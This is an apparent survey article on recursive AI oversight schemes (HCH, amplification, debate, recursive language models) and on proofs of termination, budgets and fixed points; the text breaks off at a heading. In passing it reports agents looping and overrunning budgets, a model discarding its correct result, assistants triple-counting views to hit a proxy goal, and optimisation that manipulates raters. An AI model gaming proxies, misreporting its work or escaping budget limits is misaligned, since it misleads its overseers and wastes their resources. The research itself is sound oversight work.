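# Limits on recursive consultation in AI oversight: termination, context size and degenerate answers

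## What does it mean for an overseer to consult itself?

A consultation scheme is a procedure in which whoever answers a question may ask the same procedure further questions. AI safety researchers have proposed several schemes for supervising AI systems whose work no single person could check. The overseer, written H in formulas, is the person or model whose judgment the scheme extends. Typically H receives a hard question, splits it into easier ones (the split is called a decomposition), gives those to copies of H or to a model that imitates H, and combines the replies. The copies may do the same with the questions they receive.

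The need for self-consultation comes from how developers train AI systems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal, the labels or rewards from which a model learns. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. But nobody can reliably perform or judge tasks that the paper calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Developers could wait a few years to see how a policy affects economic growth, but that is far too slow for training. They often use a measurable proxy instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for high ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

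*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the same difficulty as a series of increasingly hard cases. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success at others, such as a robot's backflip, without being able to perform them. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot, so a second system has to point it out. The second system may also be mistaken, which calls for another criticism, and so on. Size is a separate obstacle. A question may come with a 10-gigapixel image, or the whole internet, and a person who could judge any small part of it still cannot look at all of it.

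### Four schemes

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised case. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and the definition sets no limit. Nobody could build this, because it needs perfect copies of a person, and each copy would have to stay frozen in time while waiting for replies, as Rafael Harth noted in a comment. Christiano meant it as a target that real systems might approximate, and as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". In weak HCH the copies exchange only plain text, while in strong HCH their messages may also contain pointers, which are short names for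 data or for other agents.

Amplification replaces the copies of the human with a trained model. Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a human H working with several copies of a model X. To answer a question, H asks X a fixed number of sub-questions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then writes an answer. To compare two designs for a transit system, H might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each, then weigh the replies. In the next step, distillation, the developers train X to predict the combined system's answers. At the start X replies at random, so H answers without useful help. X then learns the answers H can give alone, which lets H manage slightly harder questions, and X learns those too. Each round involves only one level of splitting, but if all goes well X ends up approximating a team of exponentially many copies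 of H.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes this loop as two steps forward and one step back, because the newly trained model is stronger than the old one but weaker than the team it learned from. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for the version in which X simply learns to imitate the human-plus-model team. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program stood in for H on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, so they don't show whether people can split real questions this way.

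In a debate, two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a weaker judge decides who won. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing a vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a tree of every point and counterpoint, far too large to show the judge, and a debate follows a single path through it. The debaters, who each have an answer to defend, address the sub-questions that come up, whereas in amplification a separate copy of X answers each one. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues regard whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

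Recursive language models (RLMs) grew out of a more practical problem, very long inputs. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model receives only a few facts about the input, such as its length and opening words, and writes code that searches the variable, splits it and calls a model on the pieces. Its context stays short because it sees only a truncated version of the code's output. At recursion depth 0, the model can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can be RLMs themselves. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which each call opens a local context for its subproblem, works there and returns only the answer. Although the 2025 work was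 not meant for oversight, its runs left a record of every sub-question and reply, which no one can get from HCH.

### The endless tower

Readers of Christiano's post asked how the recursion would end. Richard Kennaway posed a dilemma. Because the copies are perfect, if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the imitated Hugh must ask the machine too, as must the Hugh after that. If Hugh instead answers unaided, the machine goes unused. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail by never ending. For example, a Hugh who passes each question on unchanged builds "an infinite tower that never does any work".

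The dilemma arises only if every copy of Hugh receives the same question. In the version Vaniver prefers, Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he decides that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and asks a separate copy for each. The copy who gets A may ask for smaller lemmas in turn, and the copy who gets one of those may see a proof immediately. The copies are all the same man, but they behave differently because they have different questions.

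Arithmetic makes a smaller example. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a research organisation that studied such schemes, takes the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and has H ask for 300 × 5019 as one of the parts. The rest of the split could go like this:

```
351 × 5019
├── 300 × 5019
│   ├── 3 × 5000
│   └── 3 × 19
├── 50 × 5019
│   ├── 5 × 5000
│   └── 5 × 19
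└── 1 × 5019
```

Eight people take part. The two at the end of the top branch reply 15,000 and 57, and the person above them adds these, appends two zeros and passes up 1,505,700. The middle branch returns 250,950 and the last one 5,019, for a total of 1,761,669. The depth of the tree is the number of levels of calls below the first one, here 2. The branching factor is the number of sub-questions asked at a call, here 3 for the first call and 2 for the people who split their question again. A call that answers without asking any sub-questions is a leaf, and this tree has five.

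The tree is also well-founded, meaning that it contains no endless chain of questions that each depend on the next. A tree can easily fail to be well-founded. Suppose Hugh prefers the larger number first, so he answers 351 × 5019 by asking a copy for 5019 × 351, and the copy prefers to switch the numbers back. The questions then alternate forever and no one multiplies, even though no one forwards a question unchanged. The definition of HCH does not rule this out; whether it happens depends on how Hugh behaves. Kennaway concluded that Hugh must only ask questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. Vaniver suggested sending the whole list of earlier questions, so that a copy could notice a loop, and letting copies report that they had made no progress. Christiano accepted that if the questions are not well-founded, several sets of answers may fit the definition of HCH.

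Kennaway had another doubt, which the repair doesn't resolve. If the copies are all Hugh, perhaps consulting them only produces what Hugh would have said on his own, but sooner. Christiano largely accepts this. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky that includes Christiano's replies, Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

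### How much could a large tree do?

The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano to put a number on that. Suppose each person can think for one day and ask ten questions of the next level, and there are ten levels in total. What is the hardest problem such a tree could solve? If everyone above the bottom level uses all ten questions, the number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111.

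This is a tree of depth 9 and branching factor 10. A billion of its members, or nine in ten, are leaves. Together, the members do about three million years of thinking, but no chain from top to bottom contains more than ten days.

Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. One of them, cousin_it, replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to describe a typical day for the people at each level, but got no answer in the thread.

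In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky put the doubt more pointedly. He imagined agents who start the day knowing only concrete arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by evening, and then stop. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. They could carry out, step by step, a program that none of them understood, but then whatever good sense they have would no longer guide the result, and the tree was built to extend the overseer's judgment. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and that he hoped to settle this by experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed.

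Adding people to the tree doesn't help much here, because nobody gets more than a day to learn what their question means. The person who has to combine ten lemmas about curved spacetime gets the same single day as the person who multiplies 3 by 19. Christiano's guess needs a decomposition in which a newcomer can understand every question, including the ones near the top, within a day, and nobody in either discussion produced one.

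### Three ways to fail

Even a scheme with a good decomposition can go wrong in three quite separate ways.

An overseer that consults itself may never finish. Besides the plain relay, Vaniver mentions circular dependencies, in which A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A. Keeping the steps small doesn't prevent such a loop, because every message in it can be one line long and every copy can be asking a sensible question. A hard limit does ensure that the process stops. Ought proposes giving each caller a budget of calls to divide among its sub-calls, and RLMs have a maximum depth. But a process that is certain to stop can still be very wasteful. Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, make hundreds to thousands of sub-calls for a single simple task on which GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, would make about ten, and they had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's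 instructions.

A participant may also have to read more than it can. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million elements. H has only 15 minutes, so if every message must spell out its contents, H cannot take in the list and the scheme fails before the first sub-question. The same problem arises without recursion. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions about collections of 1,000 documents, which ran to between 6 and 11 million tokens (word fragments). The model's context window, the most text it can read in one call, was 272,000 tokens, and a single call scored zero. An RLM built on GPT-5 answered 91.3 percent of the questions at depth 1 and 88 percent at depth 0, where it had code but no sub-calls. On this task, then, nearly all of the gain came from keeping the text outside the window rather than from consultation.

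A consultation can also end, and keep each participant's reading manageable, but still return a worthless answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3-Coder had to list all pairs of users who had asked certain kinds of question. It used sub-calls to sort 787 questions by type in batches of about a hundred, then computed the pairs in code and stored them in a variable. The stored list was correct if the sub-calls had sorted the questions correctly, but the model never returned it. It checked and regenerated the list, repeated the procedure several more times, and finally had the top-level model write out a new answer, which was wrong.

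In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, H returned an empty answer, the symbol "?", whenever the replies to its sub-questions were inconsistent or inconclusive. This is reasonable, but "?" is easy to predict, so a model that has learned to output it is easy to mistake for one that has learned the task. The researchers therefore excluded those answers when they measured whether the model was ready for harder problems.

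Errors of this kind can start anywhere in the tree. Ought points out that a mistake by the person at the top ruins the overall answer, and that a mistake further down can do so too if whoever receives it isn't careful. Some errors can't be blamed on any one participant. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes the subgoal of increasing views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, achieves this by counting each view three times.

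## What guarantees that the consultation ends?

Loops like Hugh's alternating multiplications have already cost people money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that deployed four AI research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when a $47,000 bill arrived. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed reports, from 2023 to 2026, of language-model agents overrunning their budgets.

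The designer of a consultation scheme has to prevent such loops. They can restrict which questions H may ask, limit the total work across the tree, rely on most calls leading to very few further questions, or take the decision to ask away from H.

### Questions that keep getting smaller

Kennaway's rule from the comments on Christiano's post, to ask only "smaller" questions, needs a definition of "smaller". One definition gives every question a rank, which is a whole number of zero or more, and requires each sub-question to have a lower rank than the question it came from.

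The proof is by induction on rank. A question of rank 0 can't have sub-questions, because no lower rank exists, so whoever receives it answers directly. If every question with a rank below r gets an answer in finite time, then so does a question of rank r, because H asks a finite number of sub-questions, all with ranks below r, and can combine the replies once they arrive. Questions of every rank therefore get answers. A chain of calls that starts from a question of rank r goes at most r levels down, so if each person asks at most b sub-questions, the tree has at most 1 + b + b² + … + bʳ calls.

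The ranks have to be whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, a question of rank 1 could lead to one of rank 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the ranks would fall forever. Each person must also finish their own share of the work, which a time limit can ensure.

For 351 × 5019, the number of non-zero digits can serve as a rank. The opening question has six, 300 × 5019 has four, 3 × 19 has three and 3 × 5000 has two. Swapping the numbers to get 5019 × 351 leaves the count at six, so the rule forbids it. The rule also forbids some sensible questions. Someone who receives 300 × 5019 might want to drop the zeros and ask for 3 × 5019, which also has four non-zero digits. Adding the total number of digits as a tie-breaker allows this, because the rank becomes a pair that falls from (4, 7) to (4, 5). Pairs in this dictionary order can't fall forever either. But we can no longer tell from the starting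 rank how long the chain can be, because the second number can increase by any amount whenever the first one drops.

Programmers use the same method. In Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, a function defined this way needs a measure, which may be a pair, and a proof that the measure falls with each recursive call. The usual Fibonacci function calls itself on n − 1 and n − 2, so it needs proofs that n − 1 < n and n − 2 < n. These hold only because the function answers directly when n is 0 or 1. In Lean's whole numbers, 0 − 1 is 0, which isn't a decrease. Lean also rejects some functions that would end. A function that finds the depth of a tree by calling itself on each branch fails at first, because the programmer has to supply the fact that the branch belongs to the tree.

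It's hard to see what the measure would be for the questions people want HCH to answer, such as which of two transit designs is better. Length in words doesn't work, because a useful sub-question about how a tram would affect the shops on one street may be longer than the original question. Hugh also chooses his sub-questions after reading earlier replies, so the measure has to fall for every question he might ask.

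Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass along numbers to inform the copies how subdivided a question has become. Suppose instead that the number counts down with each consultation, and a copy who receives 0 must answer alone. The number is then a rank, whatever the questions are, so nobody has to judge which of two questions is smaller. However, some copies must answer questions that are still too hard for them.

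### A budget for the whole tree

A countdown limits the depth of a tree, but a tree of depth 9 can still contain more than a billion people. Christiano's meta-execution design limits the total work. Copies of an agent send each other messages and look at pieces of the problem to decide together what a more powerful agent should do next.

The first agent receives a budget of, say, 10⁹ operations. Viewing an object uses one operation, and so does sending a message. An agent that sends a message and expects a reply must also hand over part of its remaining budget for the recipient to use in finding the answer. The recipient may return whatever it doesn't use. An agent with no budget left must reply immediately, but it may reply with an error message to explain the problem and ask for more.

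Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. In the simplest version, the calls run in sequence. One H works for 15 minutes and leaves notes, the next H continues from them, and each sees how many calls remain. In the recursive version, H sets a maximum number of calls for each sub-call. When the sub-call returns, H's own budget falls by the number the sub-call actually used.

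Christiano's rule deducts the operations from H's budget before the work starts, while Ought's deducts them afterwards. Both give the same result as long as H waits for each reply before asking another question. If H could ask several questions at once, it might have ten calls left and start two sub-calls that are allowed eight each, which together could use sixteen. A scheme with parallel calls therefore has to reserve the budget for each sub-call before it starts.

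To prove that the total work can't exceed the root's budget, suppose an agent receives B operations, spends c of them itself and passes b₁, …, bₖ to k recipients. Leave refunds aside for a moment. The agent can't use or give away more than it has, so

c + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

Each message uses one operation, so every recipient gets at most B − 1. The budget is therefore a rank that falls at each level of the tree, so the tree must end. Induction on B shows that an agent and everyone it consults, directly or indirectly, spend at most B in total. An agent with a budget of 0 spends nothing. For a larger B, suppose the claim holds for every smaller budget. The k recipients and their own helpers then spend at most b₁ + … + bₖ, and adding the agent's own c operations gives at most B. Refunds don't change this, since they only return unspent operations.

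Here is a tree with a budget of 10:

```
root: 10 = 2 messages + 4 + 4
├── child: 4 = 2 messages + 1 + 1
│   ├── grandchild: 1 = 1 view
│   └── grandchild: 1 = 1 view
└── child: 4 = 2 messages + 1 + 1
    ├── grandchild: 1 = 1 view
    └── grandchild: 1 = 1 view
```

The root uses 2 operations, the children use 4 in total and the grandchildren use another 4, which makes 10. Six of these are messages, and the other four view objects. In general, a tree of this shape with depth d needs 3 × 2ᵈ − 2 operations. Christiano's budget of 10⁹ operations would allow a depth of 28, with about 268 million leaves that each view one object. If every agent just relays the question, a budget of 10 allows ten messages, and the eleventh agent must reply because no operations remain. The consultation then ends without any agent having worked on the question.

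The proof depends on no operation in a budget being used twice. Suppose each agent sends two messages and gives both recipients a full copy of its remaining budget. The budgets still fall, from 10 to 8 to 6 and so on, and the tree still ends, but it performs 62 operations instead of 10. *Token Budgets* tests a protection against such mistakes in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses one budget twice. Every action that an agent can repeat must also use up some of its budget. Christiano's rules specify how much views and messages use but don't mention creating a new agent, which is another of the basic actions. If that used no budget, an agent could go on creating others forever.

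A further difficulty with language models is that providers charge by the token and, as Ye and Tan point out, the total is known only after the model has finished writing. In their test with 50 research topics, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. A weaker guarantee still holds if calls run one at a time and no single call can use more than L tokens, because a monitor that checks between calls then keeps the total below B + L.

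*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves the same kind of bound for six resources at once, by the same kind of induction. Retries draw on the parent's budget, so they can't break the bound. If the developers know in advance which agents will delegate to which, a program can check all the sums before the first model call. This suits a fixed plan better than it suits Hugh, who decides what to ask as the replies come in.

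### Few enough calls on average

A scheme might also end without any enforcement, if most calls ask no sub-questions. Mathematicians study this with branching processes, which are models of family trees in which each member has a random number of children. Assume that every call makes a random number of sub-calls with mean m, always from the same distribution and independently of the rest of the tree. There is one call at the top, and we expect m calls on the next level, m² on the one below, and so on. When m is below 1, the expected size of the tree is

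1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

If each call makes m sub-calls on average, the expected total is 2 calls when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. When m is exactly 1, the tree ends with probability 1 (unless every call makes exactly one sub-call), but its expected size is infinite. When m is above 1, the tree has some chance of never ending.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies this model to AI agents that create other agents, some of which receive permission to take irreversible actions such as deploying code. Only the agents with permission count towards the mean. If each authorises 1.4 further agents on average, following a Poisson distribution, the chain of authority has a 51.1 percent chance of continuing forever.

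Even when the mean is below 1, the size of any particular tree is hard to predict. Suppose a call makes two sub-calls with probability 0.45 and none otherwise, so that m is 0.9 and the expected size is 10. More than half of all trees then consist of a single call, but a few grow very large, so the standard deviation is about 31. Wang warns that a real tree may be much larger than expected, and therefore doesn't rely on the mean for safety. The proposal also has a hard budget, which in this case limits the total probability of harm.

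The independence assumption is a bigger problem, since hard questions tend to have hard sub-questions. If nine in ten questions need no help and the tenth leads to an average of 1.5 sub-questions that are just as hard, the mean number of sub-questions across incoming questions is 0.15. That is below 1, but a hard question may still start a tree that never ends.

It is also hard to measure m. In any finished tree, everyone except the person at the top answers exactly one sub-question, so there is one fewer sub-question than there are people. The multiplication of 351 by 5019 took eight people and seven sub-questions, a mean of 7/8 per person. A developer who looks only at finished runs will always find a mean below 1, even if m is above 1. A fair estimate has to include the runs that someone had to stop.

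### Taking control away from the model

An ordinary RLM keeps running code until the model declares that it has finished, and nothing forces it to do so. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, replace this open-ended loop with a fixed program. They call the result λ-RLM. Its core is a short recursion:

$$
\Phi(P)=\begin{cases}M(P) & \text{if } |P|\le\tau\\ \text{Reduce}(\oplus,\ \text{Map}(\Phi,\ \text{Split}(P,k))) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
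$$

Here P is the input text, |P| its length, M the language model and τ the leaf limit, which is at most the size of the context window. If the text is within the leaf limit, the model reads it and answers. Otherwise the program splits the text into k pieces, applies itself to each and joins the results by a rule ⊕, such as adding up counts. The model influences this structure only once, at the start, when it sees a short sample of the input and picks the type of task from a menu. Ordinary code then chooses k, τ and ⊕.

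The Y-combinator in the title is a formula from the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, that lets a function call itself without having a name. Applied to a function g, it unfolds into g with another copy of the whole expression inside, and this can go on without limit. λ-RLM ends because the pieces get shorter, not because of the combinator. In the proof, Roy and colleagues give each piece the rank ⌈logₖ(|P|/τ)⌉, the number of further rounds of splitting it needs, and then use the same induction as for Hugh's questions.

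They assume that the model halts within a bounded time on any input that fits its window. They also assume that every other operation always returns a result, and always the same one for the same input. Theorem 1 then says that the program ends on any input of finite length n, after exactly

$$
k^d+1 \text{ model calls, where } d=\lceil\log_k(n/\tau)\rceil .
$$

The extra call is the one that picks the type of task.

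Theorem 2 concerns cost, and adds the assumption that a longer input never costs less than a shorter one. If C(τ) is the cost of a model call on a full-size leaf and C⊕ the cost of one joining step, the total cost T(n) satisfies

$$
T(n)=k\,T(n/k)+C_\oplus,\qquad T(n)\le\frac{nk}{\tau}\,C(\tau)+\frac{nk-\tau}{\tau(k-1)}\,C_\oplus .
$$

(A third theorem, on accuracy, needs further assumptions.)

Suppose an input has 1,000,000 tokens, the leaf limit is 100,000 and each split produces two pieces. The pieces have 500,000 tokens after one round, 250,000 after two and 125,000 after three. These still exceed the limit, so a fourth round cuts them to 62,500. The depth is 4, there are 16 leaves, and the model makes 17 calls. The bound in Theorem 2 is 20 full-size leaf calls and 19 joins, somewhat more than the 16 shorter calls and 15 joins the program actually uses.

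The count of 17 calls is right only if the program joins the results without using the model. Code can add up counts but can't merge two summaries into one, so for summaries Roy and colleagues have the program string the partial results together and give them to the model again. Doing this once, at the top, brings the total to 18 calls, and doing it at all 15 joins brings it to 32. When they had the model do the joining on a counting task, the time per question rose from 62 to 108 seconds. Theorem 2 accounts for the extra calls through C⊕, but the count in Theorem 1 leaves them out. The estimate that the program makes before it runs is also too low when the model does the joining, because it includes only one join per level, which would be 4 here instead of 15.

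The program still ends in these cases as long as the results to be joined fit in the model's window, since the assumption about halting doesn't cover longer inputs. With two pieces, keeping each reply a little under half the window would be enough, as that leaves room for the instructions. Some plans also discard irrelevant pieces before the model reads them, and 17 is a maximum for those plans.

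λ-RLM gets its guarantee cheaply because it cuts up a text. Every text has a length, the program can cut it anywhere, and each leaf does the same task on a different stretch. When Hugh reduces a conjecture to three lemmas, he isn't cutting anything up, and there is no length that has to fall. A fixed program also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected, and on some tasks strong models did better when they wrote their own code.

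### Stopping when the answer settles

A budget or a fixed program ends the work whether or not the answer is ready. In *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) propose using the state of the reasoning to decide when to stop. They represent that state as a graph of claims, partial answers and open questions. Links show which items support, require or contradict each other, and each item has a confidence weight.

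In every round the system does two things. Expansion, written Pₑ, adds a piece of evidence e. Consolidation, written Q, tidies the graph, for example by merging duplicate claims and reducing the weight of the weaker side in a contradiction. The system turns the graph into a list of numbers θ and compares the results of doing the two steps in either order:

$$
\Omega(\theta;e)=\lVert Q(P_e(\theta))-P_e(Q(\theta))\rVert .
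$$

If this "order-gap" is small, it makes little difference whether the system tidies up before or after reading the new evidence, and the state has probably settled. The system stops when the average gap over the last few rounds falls to a chosen threshold.

The supporting theory makes two strong assumptions. The first is that consolidation is a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, so it leaves exactly one state unchanged. The second is that once the system is in that state, no further evidence changes it. Guha and colleagues then prove when the gap is informative near that state: every direction in which the state might still move has to affect the gap for at least one possible piece of evidence. They state that this doesn't show that the system has come close to its final state or that its answer is correct. The algorithm's maximum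 number of rounds, not this proof, guarantees that the consultation ends.

They report no experiments, only a worked example in which the state consists of a confidence c and an uncertainty u. Evidence of relevance α raises c by α(1 − c), and consolidation multiplies u by 0.9(1 − c). The order-gap is 0.9α(1 − c)u. As they acknowledge, the example breaks the contraction assumption, because consolidation never changes c and so can't bring two different levels of confidence closer together. The example also mostly breaks the assumption about evidence, because consolidation leaves any state with u = 0 unchanged, but relevant evidence still raises c unless c is already 1.

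The example starts with c = 0.20 and u = 0.80. Five pieces of evidence arrive with relevance 0.05, 0.35, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.025 and an average over two rounds, the system stops after the fourth piece, at a confidence of 0.718. The fifth would have raised it only to 0.732, so the rule seems to work well.

But the result depends on the order of the pieces. If two of the weak ones come first, the gaps are 0.029 and 0.019, the average is 0.024, and the system stops with a confidence of 0.278 before it has read either of the relevant pieces. In a random order, this would happen three times in ten. Guha and colleagues warn about relevant evidence that can never turn up and suggest a check for it, but the evidence here passes that check and arrives too late. Because α is a factor in the gap, a couple of irrelevant documents have the same effect on the stopping rule as a finished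 investigation. A longer averaging window would still fail on a long enough run of irrelevant documents.

### What a budget doesn't buy

A hard limit guarantees a reply, but the reply may be only an error message. Suppose that each grandchild in the tree with a budget of 10 needs to view two objects. Each can view one and must then report that it has run out. Neither the children nor the root have any budget left for another attempt, so after ten operations the root receives only a report that the budget was too small. A budget of 14 would have been enough.

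For some behaviour, no budget is enough. If Hugh and his copies keep switching between 351 × 5019 and 5019 × 351, each operation is used for another switch, and a budget of a billion operations ends in the same error as a budget of ten.

Ought would like a much stronger guarantee: for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation should reach that quality. The budget proof shows that the process ends whatever the budget is, but not whether any budget would be large enough to reach that quality.

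Larger budgets have also brought only small gains in practice, at least for a single agent. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that require web research. The agent answered 10.3 percent correctly with a budget of 10 searches and 10 page visits per question, 10.5 percent with 30 of each, and 12.6 percent with 100 of each, after which its performance levelled off. It left most of the largest budget unused, averaging about 14 searches per question, because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent a running count of its remaining budget, it scored 12.8 percent with the smallest budget, so part of the problem was that it had lacked this information.

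Tight limits may reduce the number of correct answers. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. In one condition the agents had a token budget, saw how much of it they had used and could make at most three attempts. In the other they had no budget and could make up to six attempts. The limits cut token use by 90 percent, and the number of problems solved fell from 42 to 37. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but a test with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of this size.

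## What is the answer when a question depends on itself?

Hugh and his copies will never finish switching between 351 × 5019 and 5019 × 351, but the definition of HCH doesn't require them to finish. It requires only that every answer matches what Hugh would say if he could consult the machine. Write M(q) for the machine's answer to a question q, and H(q, M) for the answer that H gives to q with the machine's help. HCH is then a machine for which

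$$M(q)=H(q,M)\quad\text{for every question }q.$$

Because M appears on both sides of the equation, we can use the equation to test a candidate M but not to compute one. To run the test, we give Hugh a complete table of questions and answers. He answers every question afresh, looking up his sub-questions in the table. If the table matches all his answers, it passes and is called a fixed point. This test doesn't depend on where the table came from, so a table can pass even if real copies of Hugh would wait forever for each other's replies.

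Christiano's post also defines versions that someone could build. For a prediction algorithm P, the machine's answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same machine. He warns that this differs from P's prediction of HCH, and that it is easier to implement but will generally predict less well. The equation has the same form as before, with a predicted human in place of the real one, so it has the same problem when a question depends on itself.

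### When no question depends on itself

If the questions are well-founded and Hugh is deterministic, exactly one table passes. To build it, Hugh fills in the leaves, then the questions that depend only on leaves, and so on upwards.

No other table can pass. Suppose two tables both pass but give different answers to some question q. Hugh begins work on q in the same way whichever table he has, so he asks the same first sub-question. If both tables give the same reply, he asks the same next sub-question. If they gave the same reply every time, he would reach the same answer to q with either table, and one of the tables would fail. So the tables must give different answers to one of the sub-questions. The same reasoning then applies to that sub-question, and to one of its own sub-questions, without end. But a well-founded set of questions has no endless chain of sub-questions, so two such tables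 can't exist.

If Hugh sometimes answers at random, the argument still works for the probability of each answer, provided the machine draws every reply independently.

A unique answer can still be wrong. If Hugh firmly believes that 3 × 19 is 67, exactly one table passes, and it gives 351 × 5019 as 1,762,669, which is too large by 1,000.

### Relaying, reversing and persuading

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a new tram line would pay for itself, and he sends the question on unchanged and returns whatever answer he gets. The equation becomes M(q) = M(q). Any answer satisfies this, even one that has nothing to do with the question. The two multiplications have a similar problem, because Hugh accepts any number for 351 × 5019 as long as the table gives the same number for 5019 × 351.

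Other questions have no definite solution. Someone asks Hugh, "Will the answer to this question be 'no'?", and he puts the same question to the machine. If the machine replies "yes", Hugh sees that the answer wasn't "no", so he answers "no". If it replies "no", he answers "yes". Either way, the machine's answer can't match Hugh's.

A machine that answers by tossing a fair coin does pass. If the machine says "yes" with probability p, Hugh says "yes" with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities are equal when p is 1/2. The machine has to toss the coin again for every call. If it tossed once and wrote the result in the table, Hugh would read a definite answer and reverse it as before. Even with a new toss each time, the answer is random, so the person who asked learns nothing from it.

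In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised the more worrying possibility that HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. Suppose Hugh knows the right answer to every question but always asks a copy for a second opinion before answering. A table of right answers is consistent with his behavior, but so is a table with the universal answer in every entry, because Hugh reads it and repeats it. A milder example from cousin_it is a conviction that God exists, together with the belief that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy could hold this view because the next one does.

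The text doesn't have to work every time. Suppose Hugh asks for two second opinions, and each time he reads the universal answer it persuades him with probability 3/4. If a share u of the machine's answers are universal, the share of Hugh's answers is

$$1-(1-\tfrac34 u)^2 .$$

This equals u when u is 0 or 8/9. With two readings per person, any text that persuades more than half the time can keep spreading, because each copy produces more than one further copy on average. This is again the condition for survival in a branching process.

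In a well-founded tree, the leaves receive no replies that could persuade them, so the all-universal table fails. A leaf could still produce a persuasive text unprompted and send it upwards.

Christiano accepted that HCH "isn't uniquely defined" in such cases. He replied that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

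### Why random answers always have a solution

Probabilities can solve other yes-or-no questions, as a coin solved the reversing question. For a single question, let f(p) be the probability that Hugh says "yes" when the machine does so with probability p. On a square with sides from 0 to 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there f(p) = p. When Hugh relays the question, the graph is the diagonal itself. When he reverses the answer, the graph slopes down from the top left corner to the bottom right and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

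Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many dimensions. Any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. Suppose there are finitely many possible questions and answers, as when every message must fit on a page. A random table then consists of one list of probabilities for each question. The set of these tables is closed and bounded, and it is convex because any weighted average of two tables is also a table.

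The remaining condition is continuity, which means a small change in the table must cause only a small change in the probabilities of Hugh's answers. Suppose he asks at most b sub-questions and the machine draws each reply independently. The probability that he reads a particular series of replies is a product of at most b entries in the table. The probability of each of his answers is a sum of such products, weighted by his own choices, so it is a polynomial in the entries and therefore continuous. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees that at least one random table passes, whatever Hugh is like.

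Continuity can fail if Hugh learns more than a sample of the machine's answers. Suppose he asks the reversing question three times and goes against the majority. If the machine answers "yes" with probability p, Hugh says "yes" with probability 1 − 3p² + 2p³, which still crosses the diagonal at 1/2. More calls make the curve steeper, but it stays continuous. Now suppose the machine gives him the exact value of p, and he says "yes" if p is below 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The curve jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, so not even a random table passes.

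The theorem guarantees only that a solution exists. "Tuesday" qualifies as a solution to the tram question, just as a careful forecast would.

### Leaving a blank or tossing a coin

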